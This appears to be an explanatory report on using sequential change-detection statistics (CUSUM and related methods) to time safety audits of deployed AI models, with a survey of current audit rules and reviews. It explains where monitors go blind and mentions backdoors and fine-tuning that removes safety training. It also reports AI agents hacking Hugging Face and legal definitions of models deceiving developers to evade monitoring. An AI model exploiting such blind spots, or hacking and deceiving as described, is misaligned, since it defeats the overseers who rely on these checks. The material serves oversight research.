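# Quickest change detection as a way to schedule safety audits of deployed AI systems, and what detection costs in performance

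## What does quickest change detection do, and how could it schedule an audit?

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with detecting a change in the distribution of a stream of observations as early as possible, with few false alarms. It grew out of factory quality control. In the 1920s and 1930s Walter Shewhart developed control charts, on which an inspector plots each measurement and steps in when one falls outside fixed limits. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements instead of judging each one alone. His procedure, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, is still the best known. Engineers use it and related methods to detect failing machines, network intrusions and the first signs of an epidemic.

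Firms that run AI systems have a similar problem. A model that behaved acceptably at release may behave differently months later because the developer updated it, different people now use it, or someone found a way around its safeguards. A thorough examination would probably reveal the change, but it is too expensive to run every hour. The question is whether a firm could use a procedure like CUSUM to decide when to examine the system, and how much money it would spend, how much service it would lose and how much harm would go undetected if it did.

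### A deployed model as a stream of scores

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the basic method for the text-generating models behind chatbots. Each completed interaction consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback from the user or a software tool. A scoring rule turns the interaction into a number, such as 1 if an automatic grader flagged the answer as unsafe and 0 if it did not. As scores arrive, an alarm goes off when a statistic computed from all the scores so far passes a threshold. Xie's list of actions to take after an alarm includes recalibrating the system, auditing it, calling in human reviewers and suspending a feature.

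A *monitor*, such as the automatic grader, is cheap to run continuously but not very informative. An *audit* is a more expensive and informative examination, such as an expert review, a full evaluation suite or an outside assessment. Quickest change detection uses the monitor's scores to decide when to raise an alarm. An alarm means only that the scores no longer look normal, so an audit is needed to find out why.

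In the standard model, scores up to some time ν, the *change point*, come from a distribution f₀ that describes ordinary operation, and every later score comes from a changed distribution f₁. The operator does not know ν or whether a change will happen. The basic theory assumes that the operator knows both distributions and that the scores are independent. For AI systems, f₁ is usually unknown, and how to handle that case is a large subject in itself.

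### CUSUM by hand

The evidence in a single score x is its likelihood ratio, L(x) = f₁(x)/f₀(x), which is how many times more probable that score is after the change than before it. CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these ratios and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\ W_{n-1} + \ln L(X_n)\bigr), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The alarm comes at the first n for which Wₙ reaches the *alarm threshold* A.

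Suppose the monitor is a deliberately crude grader that flags 10% of answers in normal operation and 50% after the change. A flag is five times as likely after the change as before, so it adds ln 5 = 1.61 to the total. A pass is 0.5/0.9 times as likely, so it subtracts 0.59. Suppose also that A is 3 and the change comes after the fourth answer.

| Answer | Grader | Added to the total | W |
|---|---|---|---|
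| 1 | flag | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 2 | pass | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 3 | pass | −0.59 | 0.43 |
| 4 | pass | −0.59 | 0 (the sum is −0.15) |
| 5 | flag | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 6 | pass | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 7 | flag | +1.61 | 2.63 |
| 8 | flag | +1.61 | 4.24, alarm |

The first flag occurred by chance in normal operation, and three passes cancelled it. The three flags after the change outweighed the one pass among them, and the alarm came four answers after the change. Without the floor at zero, a long good record would push the total far below zero, and evidence of a change would first have to bring it back up. With the floor, W always equals the evidence for a change at the most plausible past date. At the alarm in the table, that date is right after answer 4, when the total was last zero.

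Before the change the average contribution of an answer is 0.1 × 1.61 − 0.9 × 0.59, or about −0.37. Afterwards it is about +0.51. The signs are no accident of this example. After a change the average log-likelihood ratio is

$$D = \sum_x f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the changed from the normal distribution, which is positive whenever the two differ. Before a change the average is minus the same divergence with the distributions swapped, so it is negative. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, motivate CUSUM by exactly this switch from a downward to an upward drift. D is the *information rate*: the average evidence for the change that each observation brings once the change has happened.

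Choosing the threshold is harder. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) plot a noisy series with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see in the plot. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the shift 60 observations later. Lowering the threshold to 1 would speed up detection, but on this series it produces a false alarm at observation 112.

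### How fast can detection be?

Comparing procedures requires a measure of false alarms and a measure of delay. The usual measure of false alarms is the *mean time to false alarm*, γ, which is the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. It is often called the average run length.

*Detection delay* is the number of observations between the change and the alarm, and it can be averaged in different ways. Lorden (1971) founded the worst-case theory in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*. His measure is the average delay for the least favourable change point and the least favourable history of observations before it. Pollak later proposed a milder measure in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, which keeps the worst change point but averages over the histories in which no alarm has yet gone off.

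Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, argues that Lorden's and Pollak's measures differ mainly in what they assume about the timing of the change, rather than in how pessimistic they are. Pollak's assumes that the timing is independent of what the operator has observed, while Lorden's allows it to depend on those observations. Such dependence is easy to imagine for a deployed model. A developer might patch the model after a run of complaints, or a user might change tactics after a run of refusals. A simulation that puts the change at an arbitrary position therefore makes Pollak's narrower assumption, and Moustakides warns about comparing procedures that way. For CUSUM, the two measures give the same number. W is never below zero, so the worst moment for a change is when W is at zero, which is also where every run begins.

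Lorden's main result is that, as γ grows, no procedure with a mean time to false alarm of at least γ can have a worst-case delay smaller than about

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D},$$

and that CUSUM with A = ln γ achieves it. The upper half of this is easy to see. After the change W climbs by D per observation on average, so it needs about A/D observations to reach A. For the false alarms, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, retrace Lorden's argument. Imagine starting a fresh test at every observation, each one adding up log-likelihood ratios from its own starting point and stopping if the sum ever reaches ln γ. If nothing has changed, the chance that a given test ever stops is at most 1/γ. CUSUM raises its alarm when the first of these tests stops, and Lorden proved that this takes at least γ observations on average.

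The bound is "first-order", meaning that the ratio of the true delay to ln γ / D tends to one as γ grows, but the gap between them can still be large at any particular γ. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proves that, for every γ, CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case delay in Lorden's sense if A is chosen so that the mean time to false alarm equals γ exactly.

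The theorem assumes that observations are independent, with one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. A deployed language model hardly meets these assumptions. As Xie points out, people write prompts in response to earlier answers, and retrieved documents and tools feed back into later ones. Tze Leung Lai extended the first-order bound to dependent observations in 1998, under extra conditions, but exact optimality does not carry over.

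### Shiryaev and Shiryaev-Roberts

CUSUM uses no opinion about when the change is likely to come. Albert Shiryaev's procedure does. Suppose that at each step, if the change has not come yet, it comes with probability ρ. Let pₙ be the probability, given the first n scores, that it has already come. The operator first allows for a change at the next step and then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that the change has come by the likelihood ratio of the new score:

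$$\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}} = L(X_{n+1})\cdot\frac{p_n+(1-p_n)\rho}{(1-p_n)(1-\rho)}, \qquad p_0 = 0.$$

The rule raises an alarm when pₙ reaches a set level. If that level is 95%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. If ρ is right and the scores are independent, no other rule with the same chance of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

The same procedure has another form, which uses pₙ/((1−pₙ)ρ) as its statistic. Letting ρ shrink to zero in that form gives the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which needs no prior:

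$$R_{n+1} = (1+R_n)\,L(X_{n+1}), \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

R adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible past change points, whereas CUSUM uses only the most plausible one. When nothing has changed, R rises by exactly one per observation on average, so the mean time to false alarm equals the average value of R at the alarm. A threshold of γ therefore guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ observations. On the eight answers in the table, with a threshold of 20 (equivalent to 3 on CUSUM's logarithmic scale), R is 48 after the seventh answer, so the alarm comes one answer sooner than with CUSUM.

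A single run can't establish which procedure is faster. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky compared the two in 2009 and, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, found CUSUM faster for changes that come early and Shiryaev-Roberts faster for changes that come late. To first order, both have a delay of ln γ / D, so for scheduling audits the choice between them matters much less than the size of D.

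### Rare harms are slow to detect

Suppose a grader flags 1% of a model's answers in normal operation, and a change doubles that to 2%. Then

$$D = 0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01} + 0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99} \approx 0.0139 - 0.0099 \approx 0.0039.$$

If the operator accepts one false alarm per million graded answers, ln γ is 13.8 and the delay is about 3,500 graded answers. If the harm is a hundred times rarer, so that its share rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, D falls to about 0.000039 and the delay grows to about 360,000 graded answers. A service that grades 10,000 answers a day would then wait five weeks instead of under nine hours.

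Nearly all the evidence for a change comes from flagged answers, and when flags are rare, collecting enough of them takes a long time. In both cases, about 70 flagged answers arrive between the change and the alarm, compared with about 35 at the normal rate. The delay therefore spans many answers and days but relatively few incidents. If the harm is rare and grave, though, 35 extra incidents may be far more than anyone would accept.

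Small shifts also take a long time to detect, because they make D small. If the share of flagged answers rises from 1% to 1.1%, D is about 0.00005 and the delay is around 280,000 graded answers. Halving a small shift roughly quadruples the delay.

These figures are pessimistic because A = ln γ is a conservative threshold. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, give a sharper approximation for CUSUM, in which the mean time to false alarm is e^A divided by both D and the square of a constant smaller than one. They tested it by simulation on observations whose mean quadruples at the change. A threshold that guarantees a mean of 13 observations before a false alarm gave a mean of 121.

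When D is small, the gap is far wider. In the 1%-to-2% example, a threshold of 13.8 gives a mean time to false alarm of more than 250 million answers, not one million. An operator who wants one false alarm per million answers could set the threshold A near 8.3 and detect the change after about 2,100 answers. The same correction brings the detection time for the rare harm below 100,000 answers, though that is still about 45 times as long as for the common one.

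### What the mean time to false alarm leaves open

γ is only an average. Even if the model never changes, CUSUM will sooner or later raise an alarm, because an unlucky run of flags long enough to reach any fixed threshold eventually turns up. Pollak and Tartakovsky proved that for high thresholds the waiting time is close to exponential, both for CUSUM and for Shiryaev-Roberts. In the simulation with a mean of 121 the standard deviation was 120, and the exponential curve already fitted very well.

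Because the waiting time for a false alarm is exponential, a year without one does not make one any more or less likely in the future. With γ at one million, the chance of a false alarm in the next 100,000 graded answers is always about 10%. The first false alarm has a 63% chance of arriving before the millionth answer and a 5% chance of taking more than three million answers.

Someone who wants to be 95% sure of a year without a false alarm therefore has to set γ at about twenty times the year's volume, or roughly 71 million at 10,000 graded answers a day. The delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so the first-order delay in the 1%-to-2% example rises from about 3,500 answers to about 4,600.

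### Three meanings of "scheduling"

The most modest way to use quickest change detection is to let an alarm trigger an extra audit while the regular audits continue. The operator then chooses γ according to how many needless audits are acceptable. With 10,000 graded answers a day and γ at one million, the operator should expect three or four needless audits a year. After each one, the operator resets W to zero and starts again.

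More flexibly, the operator can let the statistic W set the rate of auditing, sending few interactions to expert reviewers while W is near zero and more as it rises. The audit results then also serve as observations, much more informative than the grader's flags, and the operator has to decide how to ration the audits.

In the ambitious version, the operator drops the calendar and audits only when the alarm goes off. This saves the most money but relies most on the monitor. Suppose the model begins to do harm that doesn't change the distribution of the grader's scores. Then D is zero, W keeps drifting down, and the next audit comes only with the next false alarm, on average γ answers later. This wait grows in proportion to γ rather than its logarithm, so an operator who multiplies γ by ten to avoid needless audits also makes the wait ten times as long.

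Shiryaev's procedure also counts the passage of time as evidence, alongside the scores, so its first-order delay has D + |ln(1−ρ)| in the denominator. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that when the prior outweighs the scores, a rule that ignores the scores and stops on the date by which the change has almost certainly happened does about as well. Suppose a harm rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 answers, and the operator expects a change about once every 10,000 answers. Each answer then adds about 0.00004 of evidence through the grader and 0.0001 through the passage of time. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of auditing too early, the rule based on time alone is to audit after 30,000 answers, whatever the grader has flagged.

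## How are safety audits of deployed AI systems timed today?

As of late 2026, laws and company policies time audits by the calendar or by events such as a new model or an accident. This is roughly equivalent to auditing on a set date regardless of what the monitor has recorded. Researchers have proposed statistical alarms for hospital algorithms and for AI systems in banks, but no American state law on advanced AI requires an audit when such an alarm goes off.

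### By the calendar

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train "frontier models", which use more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A developer that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the requirement begins. The law firm Latham & Watkins says California and New York have no equivalent.

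The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. The audit provisions set no deadline for finishing the report.

The Illinois audit checks the developer more than its models. The auditor examines whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and kept adequate internal controls. The audit provisions don't require anyone to test a model, so a developer that had followed its own procedures could pass while a deployed system was getting worse. The Act also calls for a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, but the developer may specify another "reasonable schedule".

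At the federal level, companies' commitments to audits are voluntary. In September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines don't determine how often the auditors must examine anything.

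Some developers have set their own intervals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety framework called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that provides for regular "risk reports" and outside reviews of them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 of the policy committed the company to a report every three to six months. Anthropic issued one in February 2026 and another in August. The policy also allows unscheduled reviews. Since April 2026, Anthropic has authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request an outside review.

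A gap in Anthropic's safeguards continued after the first of these reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the automatic filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. If nobody at the company knew of it, a daily count of the chats the filters screened would probably have revealed it much sooner, and more cheaply than any audit.

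Audits at fixed intervals also happen on schedule regardless of any evidence that the system has changed. The best interval depends on how often changes occur and how much harm they do. A developer that knows the audit date can also prepare for it.

### After an event

The most common trigger for an audit is a new model. The Illinois Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Each developer's own framework defines what counts as substantial. In a review dated 12 March, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, examined Anthropic's report on whether a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, might sabotage the company's work.

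When a developer releases a new model, it knows the change point, so there is nothing for CUSUM to detect, but it doesn't know whether the new model is worse. Changes that happen without a release are harder to catch, for instance when users discover a way around the safeguards, and a rule that schedules audits only for new models misses them.

A second kind of event is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has promised to take further steps. Someone has to measure whether a model has reached it, and the measurement can be late or disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November,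 almost four months after that date. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Incidents are the third kind of audit trigger. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then investigated on OpenAI's premises, at a time when a fixed schedule would not have called for an audit. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their findings.

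State laws require developers to report incidents, but a report is not an audit. Illinois allows 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, also allows 72 hours, and California's SB 53 allows 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The Illinois deadline runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so any delay in detecting the incident is added to the 72 hours. Illinois defines critical incidents mostly as harm that has already happened, such as deaths or injuries after a loss of control. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided that this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

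The EU's AI Act comes closer to continuous monitoring. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use, but it doesn't specify a statistic or an alarm limit. After a postponement, the duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

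### How long audits take and what they cost

An outside review can come months after the date of the risk claim it assesses. Anthropic concluded that, as of 15 July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low, and it published this claim 30 days later, on 14 August. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed on 20 October, after another 67 days. Other reviews from 2026 took about one to four months.

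| Trigger | Subject of the review | Date described | Review published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Claude Opus 4.6 and sabotage (METR) | 11 February | 12 March | 29 days |
| Calendar | Automated research, February report (METR) | February | 8 May | at least 69 days |
| Calendar | Misalignment, August report (Jurkovic and colleagues) | 15 July | 20 October | 97 days |
| Calendar | Automated research, August report (METR) | 15 July | 5 November | 113 days |
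| Incident | Hacking of Hugging Face (beSpacific) | 7–13 July | by 31 August | at most 49 days |

Much of the 97-day lag probably comes from writing, questioning and clearing documents rather than from examining the system. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. The three investigators at OpenAI spent six days on the premises.

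More thorough document reviews can take months. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological risks in Anthropic's February report. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, had an assessment window of four weeks.

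A late review can at least draw on later evidence. METR wrote that the evidence in the February report on automated research was inadequate, partly because of a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had arrived since the model's release, including its own evaluations.

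At the 10,000 graded answers a day used in the earlier examples, 97 days is 970,000 answers. CUSUM needed about 3,500 to detect a rise in flagged answers from 1% to 2%. An alarm within hours would start the audit sooner but would not shorten it, so most of the benefit would depend on what the operator does in the meantime, such as suspending a feature.

Giving auditors better access may shorten audits. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment team, citing the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside the largest banks. METR can publish its analyses without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand. METR also had extensive internal access for a separate project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),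 which came out on 5 November, at most five weeks after the period it described. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Audit prices are harder to find than audit durations. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating models, testing safeguards and building the capacity to do both. Together that is at least $400 million a year if they spend it evenly, but this covers a whole programme and doesn't give the price of a single audit. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source of funding exists yet.

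Illinois can fine a company that skips a required audit up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. A first fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that must hire an auditor.

### By statistical alarm

Medicine has the most developed proposals for using a statistic to trigger an investigation. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024), written partly by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, considers an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. When a control chart statistic that tracks the algorithm's performance crosses its limit, a quality assurance team looks for the cause and decides whether to correct the model or the data it receives.

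Feng and colleagues limit the probability of a false alarm over a given period instead of controlling the average time until one. This guarantee is more useful for someone budgeting audits, because the chance of a false alarm in any one year is hard to infer from the average.

Feng and colleagues' main concern is that a prediction can change the outcome. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments for the patients whom the algorithm rates as high-risk, fewer of those patients return to the hospital, and correct predictions look wrong. The monitoring chart may then raise an alarm even though the algorithm is as good as before. Feng and colleagues compared six monitoring designs in simulations and did not study what hospitals actually do.

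Guidance for banks on managing model risk already calls for independent validation before use and monitoring afterwards. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, objects that this monitoring looks for changes in the environment and assumes that the model stays fixed, which is not true of a model that keeps learning in service. Nagaraj proposes running CUSUM on changes in the model itself and using the result to determine when people must step in.

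The bank and the validator first agree on a fixed set of test inputs. At each update t, the system computes δₜ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's output distributions on those inputs before and after the update. From this it subtracts κ, the divergence expected from an ordinary small update, and accumulates the rest:

$$C_t = \max\bigl(0,\ C_{t-1} + \delta_t - \kappa\bigr), \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

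The statistic C has two thresholds. When C reaches the lower threshold, h₁, the model goes through 24 hours of shadow testing, which usually means running it alongside the live system without using its answers. When C reaches the higher threshold, h₂, a person must approve the change. For h₁, Nagaraj suggests a mean time to false alarm of 250 business days, or about one needless day of testing a year.

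Nagaraj cites the theorems of Lorden and Moustakides to support CUSUM, but adds that they apply exactly only if δₜ − κ is equivalent to a log-likelihood ratio. Otherwise, Nagaraj calls the procedure "only near-optimal" and gives no bound on the loss.

The loss could be large if the operator takes the definition of κ literally and sets it to the average divergence in normal operation. C then has no downward drift before a change, so the mean time to false alarm grows with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer would make the detection delay about ten times as long.

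In the test, Nagaraj avoided this by setting κ at the 95th percentile of normal divergence. The model was a toy classifier with 24 adjustable parameters and 80 test inputs. With h₁ at 0.005, the detector raised no false alarms in 150 normal runs of 5,000 steps each. Nagaraj then added a constant shift to the weights at every step from step 50 on. The alarm came after 7 steps for the smallest shift, 1 step for a larger one and 0 steps for the largest.

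There were no false alarms in 750,000 steps, so the mean time to a false alarm was very probably above 250,000 steps, a thousand times the suggested 250. A threshold set for 250 would be lower and would detect a change at least as quickly. But Nagaraj presents the experiments as checks of the theory rather than statistical estimates, and results from a classifier with 24 parameters are weak evidence about a language model with billions.

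The choice of δₜ also limits what the trigger can detect. If the developer doesn't change the weights, δₜ stays at zero however much the users or their requests change. If the model does learn, δₜ compares each version only with the previous one, so a long series of updates that each stay below κ could move the model far from its validated behaviour without an alarm.

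## Which signals can be monitored, and what if the change is unknown in advance?

Nagaraj's detector is not alone in missing some kinds of change, because every choice of signal leaves something out. To see what, split an interaction into the prompt x, the response y and the outcome z, which is whatever happens as a result, such as whether a patient recovers. The probability of the whole interaction is

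$$p(x,y,z)=p(x)\;p(y\mid x)\;p(z\mid x,y).$$

An *input shift* is a change in the distribution of prompts, p(x). A *behaviour shift* is a change in how the model responds to a given prompt, p(y | x), and an *outcome shift* is a change in what follows from a given prompt and response, p(z | x, y). The information rate D is the sum of three terms, one for each kind of shift. A monitor that records only prompts gets only the input-shift term, and if that term is zero, it raises alarms only by chance.

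*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' records. If the hospital starts to admit more young adults, the input shift is harmless, because the training data included many young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. If it starts to admit patients much older than those in the training data, the input shift is harmful. A new strain of microbe that is especially severe in children causes an outcome shift. The records look the same, so the model makes the same predictions, but more of them are wrong.

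### What each monitor detects

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's prompts are about programming and 20% about medicine, and an automatic grader flags 0.5% of the programming answers and 3% of the medical ones, or 1% overall. If medical prompts fall to 5%, the flagged share drops to about 0.6%, and nobody is worse off. But CUSUM applied to prompt topics, with one false alarm per million prompts, would raise an alarm about 150 prompts after the change, and the audit would find nothing wrong.

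If the mix of topics stays the same but the flagged share of medical answers rises from 3% to 8%, the overall flagged share doubles to 2%, while a monitor of topics records no change. The overall flagged share would also double if the model stayed the same and medical prompts rose to 60% of the total, so the grader's score alone can't distinguish the two cases. Recording the topic next to each flag separates them and shortens detection of the behaviour shift from about 3,500 answers to 2,300. A fixed set of medical test questions with the same flag rates would need only about 460 test answers to detect the shift.

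| Monitor | Input shift | Behaviour shift | Outcome shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed test prompts | No | If the test prompts bring it out | No |
| Grader's score on live answers | If it changes the scores | If the grader scores that behaviour | No |
| Human labels of outcomes | If it changes the outcomes | If it changes the outcomes | Yes, after a lag |

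A score summarizes the interaction, so it can lose evidence but never add any. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove this for change detection and show that only a score equivalent to the likelihood ratio keeps all the evidence. The loss can be severe. When medical prompts rise to 60%, the flags have an information rate of 0.0039 per prompt, about 1% of the topics' rate of 0.38.

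Test prompts remove input shifts altogether, because the operator chooses the inputs. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, also keep a copy of the approved model. They send each prompt to both the copy and the current model and score the two answers, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, learns to tell the models apart. An imaginary bettor starts with a stake of 1 and after each prompt multiplies it by

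$$\frac{1+\varphi(b)-\varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where b and b′ are the scores of the approved and the current model and ε is a tolerance for differences too small to matter. If the models differ by no more than ε, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The test raises an alarm at 20.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models to undo their safety training, producing ten corrupted versions of each. With 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs. When they compared a model with itself, fewer than 5% of runs produced a false alarm within 4,000 prompts. In a translation experiment, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translator after 100 prompts in nearly all of the 32 runs.

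They also found that an update can change behaviours it was never meant to affect, which is a good reason to test for those too. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on a mix of describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences made it more toxic than a deliberately "uncensored" version.

The test isn't designed to find backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only on a rare trigger. It also needs a scoring rule, which is hard to write for something like deception. It establishes whether two models differ, rather than when a stream changed. If an operator left it running on an unchanged model, the tolerance ε would shrink the stake at every step. With ε at 0.0038, one of the values in the experiments, the stake would typically fall by a factor of at least 4 million over 4,000 prompts, and the test would have to recover that loss before it could detect a later change.

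Customers who use a model only through the provider's programming interface (API) usually have no approved copy to compare it with. Providers typically offer "version-pinned" access, which suggests that the model stays the same, but customers can't verify this. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detect changes using the probabilities that some APIs return for each word fragment of an answer. These probabilities can reveal a single step of fine-tuning, but most APIs don't return them.

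*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output. It finds prompts on the border between different answers, where a tiny change in the model alters how often each answer appears, and compares those frequencies over time. On a benchmark of small model changes, it performed about as well as methods that use output probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

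These methods are fast because almost any change in the model gives them a large D, including harmless changes such as a cost-saving adjustment to the provider's infrastructure. The methods would suit a customer who wants to audit every new version of a model when the provider doesn't announce new versions.

### When the changed distribution is unknown

CUSUM needs both f₀ and f₁. An operator can estimate f₀ from months of normal operation, but can't estimate f₁ the same way because it describes a failure that hasn't happened yet.

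One remedy is to let the data choose f₁. The *generalised likelihood ratio* considers every possible change date k and every distribution f_θ in some family, and uses the combination that fits best:

$$G_n=\max_{k\le n}\ \max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=k}^{n}\ln\frac{f_\theta(X_i)}{f_0(X_i)}.$$

For a grader's flags, the best θ for a given k is the share of answers flagged since k. In the earlier CUSUM table, three of the last four of the eight answers were flagged, so G ends at 4.76, while CUSUM ends at 4.24.

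G is always at least as large as CUSUM's statistic for any member of the family, but chance flags inflate it too. If the grader normally flags 1% of answers, a single flag adds ln 100 = 4.6, because the change that best fits one flag is a jump to flagging everything. Two in a row give 9.2. In the 1%-to-2% example, CUSUM with a threshold of 8.3 had one false alarm per million answers. With the same threshold, G would raise a false alarm whenever two flags came in a row by chance, which would happen at least every 10,000 answers or so. The operator has to raise the threshold or exclude implausible changes, such as a jump to more than 20%.

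Lorden showed in 1971 that for many standard families this procedure still has a first-order delay of ln γ / D, where D is the value for the actual change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, point out that the theory mostly covers the limit of large γ, and that the procedure's memory and computing time grow with every observation. Searching only a recent window of observations limits both, but the best window length depends on the size of the unknown change.

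*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) designs for the hardest case instead. The operator specifies a class of changes that matter, finds the *least favourable* distribution in it and runs ordinary CUSUM with that distribution as f₁. Under a condition on the class, this minimises the worst-case delay across the class among procedures with the same mean time to false alarm. For example, if the operator cares about any rise in flags from 1% to 2% or more, the least favourable case is a rise to exactly 2%. The threshold ln γ still guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ, because f₀ is the same as before.

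The loss comes when the actual change differs from the one in the design. Write f̄₁ for the least favourable distribution. After a change to f₁, the statistic climbs on average by

$$D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)-D(f_1\,\|\,\bar f_1)$$

per observation instead of D(f₁‖f₀). Suppose the flagged share actually rises to 5%. With a threshold of 13.8, a detector designed for 2% takes about 550 answers, compared with 335 for one designed for 5%. If the share rises only to 1.5%, the detector designed for 2% takes about 35,000 answers instead of 12,600. Below 1.44% the statistic drifts down and the change goes undetected until a false alarm. That may be what the operator wants, if such small rises don't justify an audit.

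When the changed distribution has no convenient formula, the operator can use a distance to define the class of possible distributions. *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2023) derives a least favourable distribution for such a class and the corresponding CUSUM test, but assumes that f₀ is known.

Shin and colleagues relax this assumption as well. The operator specifies a whole class of normal distributions, such as all those in which the chance of a flag never exceeds 1%. An *e-detector* is a non-negative statistic M such that, under every distribution in the class and for every rule τ for when to stop,

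$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[M_\tau]\le \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau].$$

Here 𝔼∞ is the average when nothing changes. As with Shiryaev-Roberts, a threshold of γ therefore guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ. This holds for every γ, not only in the limit.

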